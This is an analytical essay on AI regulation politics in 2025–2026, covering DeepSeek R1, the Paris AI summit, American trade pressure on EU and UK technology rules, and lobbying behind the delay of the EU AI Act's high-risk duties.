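This explains why the AI bill grew and needed more time, but not why it was delayed in February, when the testing bill was still separate from the copyright proposals. It is also a weaker excuse than it appears, because ministers could have passed the original bill on its own. That bill would have affected a handful of companies, most of which had already accepted testing in principle. By combining the two subjects, ministers made a fairly simple safety measure wait for an agreement between the creative industries and AI developers, which neither side expected soon.

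## DeepSeek and the Paris summit, January and February 2025

Britain's testing bill was delayed in February 2025, at the end of four weeks in which Donald Trump took office, a cheap Chinese AI model caused American stocks to fall, and world leaders met in Paris to discuss AI. Because these events came so close together, their effects are hard to separate from one another and from changes already under way.

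| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump takes office and revokes President Biden's AI order; DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 21 January | Trump announces Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure |
| 27 January | Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, loses almost $600 billion in market value |
| 29 January | The European Commission publishes its Competitiveness Compass |
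| 6 February | South Korea blocks DeepSeek on official devices |
| 10 and 11 February | The AI Action Summit meets in Paris |
| 17 February | South Korea announces a plan to acquire 10,000 AI chips |

### What R1 changed

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI already had such a model, o1, but kept it proprietary. DeepSeek published its model and a paper describing its method, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

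The company started from V3, its existing large language model, and gave an experimental version mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. Training then made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Nobody had to write out solutions for the model to copy. Its score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and it began to write longer answers in which it checked its own steps. These answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 itself DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and more rounds of training.

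R1 came close to o1 on most of the tests DeepSeek reported for both models. It scored 65.9 percent on a coding test, against 63.4 for o1, and 71.5 on graduate-level science questions, against 75.7. It scored much lower than o1 on short factual questions, 30.1 percent against 47.0.

The price attracted more attention than the scores. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reports that DeepSeek said it had developed its model in two months for under $6 million, or 3 to 5 percent of the reported cost of o1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a figure of $294,000, but this covers only turning V3 into R1, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip. A latecomer would also have had to pay for a base model as good as V3, because the method would have achieved little without one.

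DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and several smaller models derived from it, and its free app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, the largest one-day loss of market value for any American company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. ASML fell nearly 8 percent, and some American power companies lost a fifth or more of their value. Investors had bet that AI would need ever more chips and electricity, and R1 made that less certain. Some thought the market had overreacted. McKenna reports that the analyst Dan Ives argued that launching one competitive chatbot was far easier than matching America's AI infrastructure, and that no major American company would build on DeepSeek.

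### Hope of catching up and fear of rules

Governments of countries behind the United States in AI could take hope from R1, because if a little-known Chinese company could nearly match OpenAI, perhaps a French or Korean one could too. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) concluded that it was possible "to do more with less", and that Stargate's half a trillion dollars already risked looking out of touch. The law firm HSF Kramer (2025), which examined what R1 meant for Britain and the EU, wrote that the model had challenged conventional wisdom about the limits of AI development.

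David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, drew a more fearful lesson from R1 on the day Nvidia's share price fell. He wrote that R1 showed the race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, which he said "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. An ally that accepted this reasoning would conclude that its own rules might keep it from taking the opportunity R1 had just revealed.

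R1 is poor evidence for Sacks's conclusion. It came from China, which had introduced binding rules on generative AI in 2023, including security assessments before release. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Biden's order was also in force when American companies built the models that R1 was measured against.

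The hopeful lesson had better support, but it did not obviously favour lighter rules. If a company can catch up quickly on a modest budget, a few months of safety testing should not ruin its chances. A minister might answer that low entry costs also bring in more competitors, so each month of delay matters more. R1 alone could not settle the disagreement, so ministers could interpret it to fit their existing views on regulation.

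### Allied decisions before 27 January

Much of the turn towards growth was already under way when Nvidia's shares fell.

| Government | Decision or position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI growth plan | Commissioned July 2024, published 13 January 2025 |
| South Korea | Presidential AI committee, to make the country a world leader in AI | September 2024 |
| EU leaders | Promise of a "simplification revolution" | 8 November 2024 |
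| France, Italy and Denmark | Doubts about the value of the AI Liability Directive | 11 November 2024 |
| Canada | AI bill lapses | Early January 2025 |
| France | Summit on "action" instead of "safety" | Planning began well before the American election |

The date of the Korean committee comes from Asia News Network's *DeepSeek’s advice for South Korea’s AI ambitions*. The French choice of theme is harder to date, but the summit was too large for its organisers to give it a new purpose in the two weeks after Nvidia's fall. It brought more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries to Paris, with around 100 side events, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS regards the change of name as the clearest sign that France wanted to discuss adopting AI, not only its dangers.

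The Commission's Competitiveness Compass came out two days after the fall but took its main goals from Draghi's report. DeepSeek could still have affected decisions that governments made in February, including the delay to the British bill and the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive. What ministers said and did is better evidence of whether it affected them than the timing is.

### What ministers tied to DeepSeek

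South Korea reacted most strongly. On 4 February the then-opposition Democratic Party held an emergency meeting on the "DeepSeek shock". Asia Business Daily's *Up to 5 Trillion Won Sought... "GPU Supplementary Budget Gains Momentum* reported that companies, legislators and the government all wanted extra money for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI. Two weeks later Choi Sang-mok, the acting president, announced that the government would acquire 10,000 GPUs within the year for a national computing centre. The country had about 2,000 at the end of 2023, according to Lokmat Times' *South Korea to secure 10,000 GPUs this year* (2025). Choi suggested that countries were now competing, not just companies, according to Lim's *South Korea wants to stockpile 10,000 GPUs* (2025).

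On 20 February Choi named DeepSeek at a meeting of the presidential committee and promised government support for a Korean version of ChatGPT, according to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet. The reasoning around the meeting, according to Venture Square's *National Artificial Intelligence Commission, 3rd National Artificial Intelligence Commission held*, was that DeepSeek had shown how better software and algorithms might overcome the dominance of the big technology companies.

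DeepSeek was only one of the reasons Seoul gave for its AI spending. Asia Business Daily's *Choi Acting President* reports that Choi also pointed to the enormous investments announced by the United States and the EU. The EU had announced its own, a response to American spending, in Paris nine days earlier. The committee and its ambitions dated from the previous autumn. DeepSeek probably made the Korean government act faster and ask for more money, but these measures added computing power and research funding without removing the AI law that the National Assembly had passed in December.

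The shock also produced new restrictions. South Korea blocked DeepSeek on official devices on 6 February, after Australia and Taiwan had done so (Lim, 2025, *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek*). These bans targeted one Chinese company's product and had little to do with the safety of AI in general. Still, they are the clearest case of allied governments changing a rule because of DeepSeek, and they made the rules stricter.

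British ministers were more relaxed about DeepSeek. The News Agents, a podcast that interviewed the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, reported that the government was "excited" by DeepSeek and was letting people decide whether to use the app. That enthusiasm fits the growth plan, by then two weeks old, but does not explain the delay to the testing bill, which one of *The Guardian*'s Labour sources had linked to Trump's election.

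The evidence from France and the Commission is less direct. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* quotes President Emmanuel Macron as telling the summit, "we have to resynchronise with the rest of the world". Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, agreed with industry that Europe had too many overlapping rules, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to cut red tape. None of them mentions DeepSeek in the passages quoted, though they may well have had it in mind, especially von der Leyen, who said that global leadership was "still up for grabs" and praised open-source AI. But EU leaders had promised simpler rules in Budapest three months earlier, and Mistral had been releasing open models since 2023, so they could have said the same things without R1.

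The DeepSeek shock explains the changes in allies' spending better than the changes in their safety rules. It is consistent with the speed and scale of South Korea's response, and it gave ministers elsewhere a vivid example to cite. There is no good evidence that the shock made any ally abandon a safety measure it would otherwise have kept.

### Investment at the Paris summit

Macron announced that France had secured €109 billion for AI over the next few years, which *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) describes as private investment in infrastructure. CSIS breaks down the EU's headline figure of €200 billion into €150 billion pledged by more than 60 European companies and investors and €50 billion added by the Commission, whereas Torchio puts the public share at €58 billion. Either way, most of the money was private and none of it had yet been spent. Von der Leyen said that €20 billion would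 go to "gigafactories", very large computing centres where European companies and researchers could train advanced models.

These plans look more like responses to Stargate than to DeepSeek. France had been seeking this kind of investment before anyone outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek, and investments of this size usually take longer than two weeks to arrange. R1 had also suggested that clever methods could make up for scarce computing power, yet European leaders promised to buy much more of it. There is a reasonable argument that cheaper AI justifies more data centres, because more people would use it and total demand for computing would rise.

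Macron used the summit to present France as Europe's leader in AI. He said the European approach was distinctive because it protected intellectual property, creativity and children. CSIS noted that he left out fundamental rights and trustworthiness, which had been central to the EU's approach since 2020. He still supported some regulation, telling the summit that "we need these rules for AI to move forward," according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

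### Vance's speech

Vance spoke on the second day and said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), his main points were that American AI would remain the world's best and the natural choice for foreign partners, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must be free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs for American workers.

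Vance invited other countries to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations". But he said that some governments were reportedly thinking of "tightening the screws" on American companies, and that America would not accept it. He complained about the EU's law on online content and about the cost of its privacy rules for small firms. Later tariff threats gave such complaints more force.

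Vance also said he was pleased to find a "deregulatory flavor" in many of the conference's discussions. Macron had set out his investment plans the day before, and the governments had weakened the summit statement before Vance arrived, so the remark is consistent with the record, though a guest might also say this out of politeness.

Vance warned his audience about cheap technology from authoritarian states, saying that accepting it meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". DW placed the remark beside the news about DeepSeek. The warning was awkward for countries encouraged by R1, because the quickest way to benefit from the model was to download it and build on it. Vance wanted allies to compete with China by buying American AI, which would have made them more dependent on US models.

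### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

The signatories of the summit's statement wanted AI to be accessible, sustainable and good for workers. They agreed to launch a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also discussed AI's energy use, apparently for the first time at a summit of this kind, but made no substantial commitments on it. They said so little about severe risks that a government could hardly have refused to sign for fear of strict safety rules.

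The United States gave no public reasons for not signing the summit statement, according to Law Gazette. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Torchio adds that they objected to a role for the United Nations and to references to existential risk. The published statement contains no warning about existential risk, so that objection may have concerned an earlier draft or the negotiations around it.

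Downing Street said Britain did not sign because the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with "harder questions" about national security. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) quotes a spokesman as saying, "This isn't about the US." A minister, Alex Norris, gave a similar denial on television, according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration*.

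Some evidence supports the official account. Britain renamed its safety institute the AI Security Institute three days later, which suggests that ministers really were thinking about security. The government signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it did not simply copy the American position. In July the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the government's explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and added that the government still intended to legislate on AI.

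The government's explanation is nevertheless hard to accept in full. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. A year later, both countries signed the New Delhi declaration, which contained even less on security. UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, welcomed the refusal in Paris partly because it kept open opportunities to work closely with American partners. Ministers probably did find the statement weak on security, but a weak, non-binding text is usually easy to sign, and they may have refused mainly because they didn't want to break with Washington.

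Neither government is reported to have mentioned DeepSeek as a reason for refusing.

### How the idea of a race becomes an argument against rules

Before the summit, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Le Monde* that governments wanting growth had to "allow innovators to innovate", and reminded readers of the innovation gap that Draghi had described. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Macron declared France "back in the AI race".

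Abiri, a law professor, examines how such language helps companies and politicians get rid of rules. The argument is that in a race, an extra month of speed matters more to national security than any danger oversight might prevent, so a country should win first and regulate afterwards. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". It turns an ordinary policy choice, on which reasonable people could disagree, into a question of national survival, and makes leniency look patriotic.

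Companies used the argument soon after the summit. In a March 2025 submission to the Trump administration, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It also argued that state AI laws might undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

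According to Abiri, the argument works only if three assumptions are all true:

1. A lead gained through lighter regulation will last.
2. Rules slow developers down enough to affect the outcome.
3. Getting there first brings more security than hasty development takes away.

Abiri's best evidence is against the first. On a website where users compare the answers of competing models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Most of the narrowing came before R1's release, so R1 made an existing trend visible to people who had not been following it. Abiri also cites DeepSeek's low training cost, but acknowledges that developing the model probably cost much more in total.

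The evidence on the second assumption is more mixed. Abiri points to a British scheme that let financial companies test new products under supervision and cut their authorisation time by 40 percent. But a scheme designed to help companies bring products to market may reveal little about the cost of testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can do harm, and considers the British government's fear that an AI law would scare off investment to be legitimate. On the third assumption, Abiri argues that a country that develops AI quickly without safeguards soon passes the same dangerous abilities to its rivals.

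Sacks's comment on R1 fits this account closely. Trump had revoked Biden's order a week earlier, on the day R1 came out, so the Chinese model cannot have been the reason for the decision and only became a justification for it afterwards.

Abiri's account fits the allies less well, and its examples come mainly from the United States and China. European leaders in Paris talked more about a race for growth and investment than about military danger. They promised companies simpler rules, but the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models still took effect that August. South Korea's leaders talked about a race just as freely, and they responded by buying chips while keeping their AI law. Talk of a race seems to make governments want to act quickly, but it does not always lead them to remove rules.

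Allies had no lead to protect, so for them the argument also needed a different first assumption, that the chance to catch up would be brief. R1 is some evidence against this, since DeepSeek came from behind and nearly matched the best American reasoning model at the time. But a country can build a good model without having an industry. Customers, engineers and data centres may stay with whoever attracted them first, which is roughly what Draghi thought had happened to Europe with the internet.

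## American trade pressure on European and British technology rules, 2025

During 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs over European and British technology rules. Tariffs could harm allied countries economically, while talk of an AI race could only persuade their governments. In the same year the EU proposed delaying part of the AI Act, and Britain did not introduce its AI bill. But most of the American complaints were about online platforms and taxes, so the threats explain less about AI policy than their timing suggests.

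### Four American moves

On 21 February, ten days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, Trump signed a White House memorandum to his trade officials, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025). He promised tariffs and other measures against foreign taxes, fines and regulations that discriminated against American companies or burdened them disproportionately. He told his trade representative to decide whether to reopen investigations into the digital services taxes of six countries, including Britain, France and Italy. These taxes fall on the revenue of large online companies, most of them American. He also ordered a review of whether British or EU rules on online content undermined free speech.

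The memorandum does not mention AI, but in it Trump asked officials to consider any regulation that "could inhibit the growth or intended operation" of American companies. That wording was broad enough to cover the AI Act, and European governments had no assurance that their AI rules were exempt.

In April the American diplomatic mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to object to the draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) first reported the letter in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) reports that the Commission confirmed receiving it. The mission called the code "excessively burdensome", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation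 of Code of Practice*.

The Commission missed its planned publication date of 2 May for the code. An official said many participants had asked for a longer consultation, so the delay may not have resulted from the American letter (Kroet 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). The same official had not noticed any change in American companies' attitude to the code since Trump took office. The Commission published the final version in July, three weeks before the duties took effect, according to Andrews (*European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

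The objectors did get some improvement in the code. Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version suited Europe's economic goals better than the first. But Google and many others had also submitted comments, so the improvement cannot be credited to the American government. Google and several other American developers then signed the code, which their government had opposed.

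In August 2025, the United States and the EU published the terms of a trade agreement in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025). The EU accepted a tariff of 15 percent on most of its exports to the United States and promised to abolish its own tariffs on American industrial goods. European officials feared that Trump might otherwise start a trade war or cut off weapons and intelligence to Ukraine, according to The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025). The EU therefore made trade concessions under American pressure.

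The EU gave up much less on technology. Both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not list any laws as examples. The EU also confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which telecoms operators would collect from online companies for the traffic they cause. The statement does not include the AI Act, although the negotiators named four EU environmental and corporate responsibility laws, including one on deforestation. The EU promised to address American concerns about those laws or to reduce the burden on companies. The negotiators could have listed the AI Act in the same way if the EU had agreed to soften it in return for lower tariffs. They may have preferred to leave such a promise unwritten, but there is no evidence of one.

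The last and most explicit of the four moves came on 24 November, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, offered in Brussels to lower the 50 percent American tariff on steel and aluminium if the EU changed its digital rules. He was inconsistent about how much change he wanted. In an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025), he said the two sides were discussing a rollback of the rules in exchange for "a cool steel and aluminum deal". *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees* (Corlin, 2025) reports that he asked the EU to apply its rules in a more balanced way, not to remove them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Lutnick meets with EU Leaders in Brussels* also uses the milder wording.

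Lutnick spoke of digital rules in general, but the dispute centred on two laws separate from the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how the largest online platforms can use their market power. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how platforms deal with illegal content and how open they must be about their practices. European Newsroom described these two laws as the most contested, and several European cases against American companies were based on them.

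### What Washington asked for and what Brussels gave

| American complaint or demand | When | What the EU did |
|---|---|---|
| Network usage fees | February 2025 | Promised in August not to adopt them |
| Customs duties on electronic transmissions | February 2025 | Agreed in August to seek a permanent worldwide ban |
| National digital services taxes | February 2025 | Made no commitment in the August statement |
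| Code of practice for general-purpose models | April 2025 | Published it in July |
| DMA and DSA | November 2025 and earlier | Left both out of the omnibus and kept enforcing them |
| AI Act's high-risk duties | No specific demand reported | Proposed a delay in November 2025 and adopted it in June 2026 |

The EU gave up little with the first two concessions, because it was charging neither the fees nor the duties. It refused to ease its platform laws, even though the Americans offered valuable cuts to steel tariffs in return. Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president in charge of competition, said that the EU's digital rules were "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025).

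The Commission's actions matched her words. The week it proposed the omnibus, it opened DMA investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. On 5 December it fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the DSA. *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation* (MacCarthy and Propp, 2025) uses this record to argue that the omnibus was mainly a response to Europe's own fear that its rules were holding back its companies.

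The dates are also evidence against simple coercion. The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November, five days before Lutnick made his offer, so the offer cannot have prompted the proposal. EU leaders had promised to simplify their rules a year earlier and had drafted most of that promise before Trump's election.

Even within the AI Act, the EU kept the rules that the United States had formally opposed in its letter of April 2025. These rules cover general-purpose models, and most of the leading developers of these models are American. The EU instead postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which also affect European banks, employers and manufacturers. American companies gained from the delay too. Nolan (2025) noted in *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* that Meta and Alphabet had complained that the Act defined "high-risk" too broadly. But a Commission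 choosing concessions mainly to please Washington would probably have started with the rules for general-purpose models.

### Signs that the pressure still mattered

MacCarthy and Propp's argument is strong against the idea that the United States dictated the omnibus, but less so against the idea that American pressure contributed to it. The best evidence for some contribution is a *Financial Times* article, republished in *The Irish Times*, in which a senior EU official described Brussels as "engaging" with Washington over possible changes to the EU's AI law and related rules. This is hard to reconcile with Ribera's statement that the rules were not up for negotiation.

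The official's word "engaging" could mean that the Commission was taking requests from the Americans, or only that it was explaining to them what it already planned to do. The claim also comes from only one unnamed person, since Nolan's article repeats the same interview. The Commission told Nolan that it was still considering whether to delay parts of the Act and that it still fully supported the Act's aims.

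The Commission may also have hoped to earn goodwill in Washington for changes it already wanted to make. When Lutnick and Greer, the trade representative, visited Brussels, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, went over the planned easing of AI and data protection rules with them, according to Mexico Business News' *US-EU Trade Talks Link Steel Tariffs to EU Tech Rules*. Delaying the high-risk duties suited this purpose because European companies wanted relief too, and the EU did not have to give up any of its power over American platforms. But Lutnick told European officials that their changes did not go far enough, according to CEPA.

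A government can also soften its rules before anyone asks because it expects trouble. The Irish Times reported that EU officials were wary of any move that might provoke the White House. This kind of influence is the hardest to test because there is no demand on record and outsiders can't distinguish it from a change of mind.

Trump's announcement of a 20 percent tariff on the EU in April 2025 came too late to be the turning point that led to the omnibus. TalTech's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an opinion article by an Estonian law lecturer, presents it as the turning point and goes furthest in blaming American pressure. But by January 2025 the Commission had already set its target for cutting regulatory burdens, and in February it announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive. The tariff announcement did change the relationship, and in August Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs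 on countries whose taxes or technology rules targeted American companies.

CEPA's analysts are more cautious, describing a "Washington Pull" that works alongside Europe's own wish for more innovation without claiming to know which is stronger. This view seems closer to the evidence. American pressure probably made officials more willing to move quickly and gave them a reason to advertise the result in Washington, but there is little sign that it determined which parts of the AI Act they delayed.

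### Whether concessions invite more pressure

Soon after Lutnick's visit, the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published a warning about the omnibus by two of its analysts. *Thrown under the omnibus* argues that the Commission weakened its own position by describing its rules as a burden on innovation, because this accepted the main American accusation against them. The paper warns that the Commission would then find it harder to defend the DMA and the DSA, and that the Americans would learn that pressure brings results.

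The analysts cite as evidence two EU attempts at conciliation in 2025. The EU accepted an unequal trade agreement in the summer, but Lutnick set new conditions for steel in November. The Commission also offered softer AI and privacy rules, and five days later he dismissed them and asked for more. Ribera called his offer "blackmail". The analysts want the EU to enforce its existing laws more firmly and to be ready to use its anti-coercion instrument, a law that allows it to retaliate when another country uses trade to force a policy change.

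This sequence fits the ECFR analysts' argument but does not prove it. The Americans had objected to the DMA for years, so Lutnick might have made the same demand without the omnibus. The EU's refusal also did not end the trade agreement. In July 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and BusinessEurope (2026), which represent American and European companies, jointly welcomed its implementation. The analysts also write mostly about the effects of the omnibus. They could be right that it encouraged further demands even if the Commission had proposed it for entirely European reasons.

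### The Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain

Britain had no AI law for the Trump administration to attack, and the British were the ones seeking a technology agreement. In July 2025 Peter Mandelson, then ambassador in Washington, wrote to Keir Starmer advising him to praise Trump's main tax and spending law during the president's visit to Scotland and to lobby for the deal while Trump was there. *Peter Mandelson advised UK PM to pile praise on Trump, emails show* (Cole 2026) describes the letter, which the British government released more than a year later.

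The United States and Britain signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September, during Trump's state visit. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, mostly in AI infrastructure.

The deal's text, which the White House published as a *Memorandum of Understanding*, contains very little about AI regulation. The two governments planned to work together on "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", but did not define the phrase or name any law. They were much more specific about nuclear power, setting targets of two years for reviewing reactor designs and one year for licensing sites. The deal is not legally binding, and either side can leave it.

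The same text supports the kind of testing that the British AI bill would have made compulsory. The two governments wanted AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to understand the most advanced models better and to exchange staff. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) describes this as strengthening and "refocusing" an existing partnership. A British minister could have argued that a short law on testing was consistent with the deal, but an American official could have replied that compulsory testing was the opposite of a pro-innovation framework.

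Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought the deal could shape British AI law over the following years. Hersey (2025), in *Where now for UK AI regulation*, saw a clear expectation that Britain would move closer to the American approach, but added that Britain was "in no rush to regulate AI anyway". The government had already postponed its AI bill in February and June, before the deal, so the deal at most gave ministers another reason not to revive it.

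In December 2025 the United States suspended its $40 billion technology deal with Britain out of frustration with Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and restrictions on American food, according to Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025). The head of the White House science office said Britain first had to make "substantial progress" in wider trade talks, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. British ministers insisted they would not negotiate away their digital rules or the tax.

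None of the reported reasons for the suspension concerned AI regulation. This suggests that the AI bill was not a major dispute between the two governments. However, there was hardly a bill by then, and if fear of American anger had already stopped it, the US would have had no reason to complain about it.

Britain's experience gives the ECFR's argument some support. The government had refused to sign the Paris statement, renamed its safety institute and shelved its AI bill, but the United States still suspended the deal over other rules. Britain's decisions had several causes, and the government may not have meant all of them as concessions, but they did not visibly make the United States more tolerant of its other policies.

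The two governments resumed talks on the deal in February 2026. In May a member of Parliament asked about the working group of ministers that was supposed to oversee it. The government's reply in June mentioned continuing discussions but no working group (UK Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). By October the deal was only partly revived and companies had dropped some of the promised investments, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). Britain still had its online safety rules and its digital services tax, which takes 2 percent of what large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users, even though Trump had renewed his tariff threats over digital taxes.

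British officials nevertheless tried to prevent new quarrels. Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as prime minister in 2026, had signalled that he would enforce technology rules more strongly. Days before he took office, British diplomats sought to reassure the Trump administration that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). They did so before his government had made any policy, though a year and a half after the British bill first stalled.

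### Threats, lost partners and dependence

American policy can affect an ally's AI rules in at least three ways. The United States can threaten to punish the ally. It can refuse to take part in joint rules, which leaves the ally to regulate alone. And an ally that depends on American models may avoid upsetting the companies or the government that control access to them, even without a threat.

Threats are the most visible of these, but there is the least evidence that they directly caused the shift. The EU and Britain mostly resisted explicit American demands. The EU kept enforcing its platform laws, and Britain kept its online safety rules and its digital services tax. Threats could still have had a broader effect, because a government already fighting over taxes and platforms has good reason to avoid a third dispute about AI. That could help explain why Britain gave up a plan that had few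 determined supporters while it defended laws already in force.

Losing the United States as a partner explains more of the shift in Britain than in the EU. After Trump revoked President Biden's order on safety reporting, a British testing law would have had no American counterpart. The EU had passed its law for a much larger market and did not need American agreement to enforce it. This difference fits the outcome, in which the EU kept its duties on the most capable models and Britain never introduced any.

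Burnham's policy in late 2026 also fits this explanation. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he told members of Parliament that common international principles should come before a British AI law, and said he would seek a G20 agreement at the November 2027 summit. But a prime minister who didn't want a bill could give the same reason, since waiting for twenty governments to agree is a politically acceptable way to postpone a law indefinitely.

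In the August joint statement, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, after which the United States would try to ease exports. These requirements were meant to keep technology from leaking to rivals and had nothing to do with the safety of AI models. But they show that Washington could attach conditions to the supply of chips on which the EU depended. Meta and other companies had also warned that the EU's approach to regulation could cut Europeans off from the most advanced services.

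Dependence on American technology also made European leaders want AI companies of their own. In the week of the omnibus, French and German leaders held a summit in Berlin on digital sovereignty, where President Macron said that Europe must not become a "vassal" in the rivalry between the United States and China. A government that wants home-grown alternatives may loosen its rules to help them grow. American hostility could therefore push the EU to prioritise growth even if no European official was trying to please Washington. This makes the effect of Trump's return harder to separate from the economic and national champion explanations.

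In Britain, dependence worked more simply. The country relies on large American cloud companies for much of its computing power, which makes it difficult to switch suppliers (Fattahi, 2025, *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*). Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said that fear of losing access to frontier models was a reason not to legislate alone. His explanation, which combines dependence with the lack of a partner, is the most direct official testimony on how American power affected British AI law. But he gave it in December 2026, so the evidence for the decisions of 2025 is still mainly *The Guardian*'s anonymous source.

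## Company lobbying and the delay of the AI Act, 2025 to July 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, six days before the first of them were due to start. Companies had asked for a delay for more than a year, and campaign groups regard the new law as a handout to large technology companies. Lobbying might explain why the EU delayed some duties and kept others, which American trade pressure explains poorly. But many governments and officials also wanted this delay, and companies usually lost when few others supported what they asked for.

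### From the first requests to the new law

The lobby group DIGITALEUROPE began leading industry calls to simplify the Act in early 2025 and published detailed recommendations that June, according to its *AI omnibus* (2026). The same month, the Commission said it was open to a pause if the tools companies needed to comply were not ready in time (MLex, *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*, 2025). By July the Polish government had drafted proposals that included a possible "stop the clock" law. The EU had already used such a law to delay corporate sustainability rules (Pinsent Masons, 2025).

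On 3 July the heads of 46 European companies and associations publicly asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen for a two-year pause in implementing the AI Act. Until then, large American companies had done most of the lobbying against the Act, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, which the American venture capital firm General Catalyst leads, but the signatories were European. They later numbered nearly 60 and included Mistral, ASML and Airbus, as well as many companies that mainly buy AI, such as the supermarket chain Carrefour and the sugar producer Südzucker. The executives welcomed "recent discussions" about postponing the Act, so by their own account the idea predated their letter.

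The Commission at first declined to offer a general grace period "at this stage", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. At the end of October it still told Euronews that it was not considering a pause, but on 19 November it proposed one.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to start the high-risk duties based on when standards or other support tools were ready. Once the Commission confirmed that they were, companies would have had six months to comply for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 12 months for AI inside regulated products. The duties would have started by December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, at the latest. The member states' governments and the Parliament preferred to make those dates fixed. If the Commission had confirmed at the end of 2026 that the tools were ready,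 the stand-alone duties would have begun in mid-2027, about five months earlier than under the final law.

Negotiators hoped for a deal in late April 2026 but could not agree on how to treat regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached one on 7 May. The Parliament approved it on 16 June and the governments on 29 June.

### What the executives requested and received

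The executives wanted to delay both the high-risk duties and the duties on general-purpose models by two years. For each set of duties, the table compares that delay with the actual outcome.

| Duties | Original start | Start after a two-year pause | Actual start | Delay granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2027 | August 2025 | None |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | August 2028 | December 2027 | 16 months |
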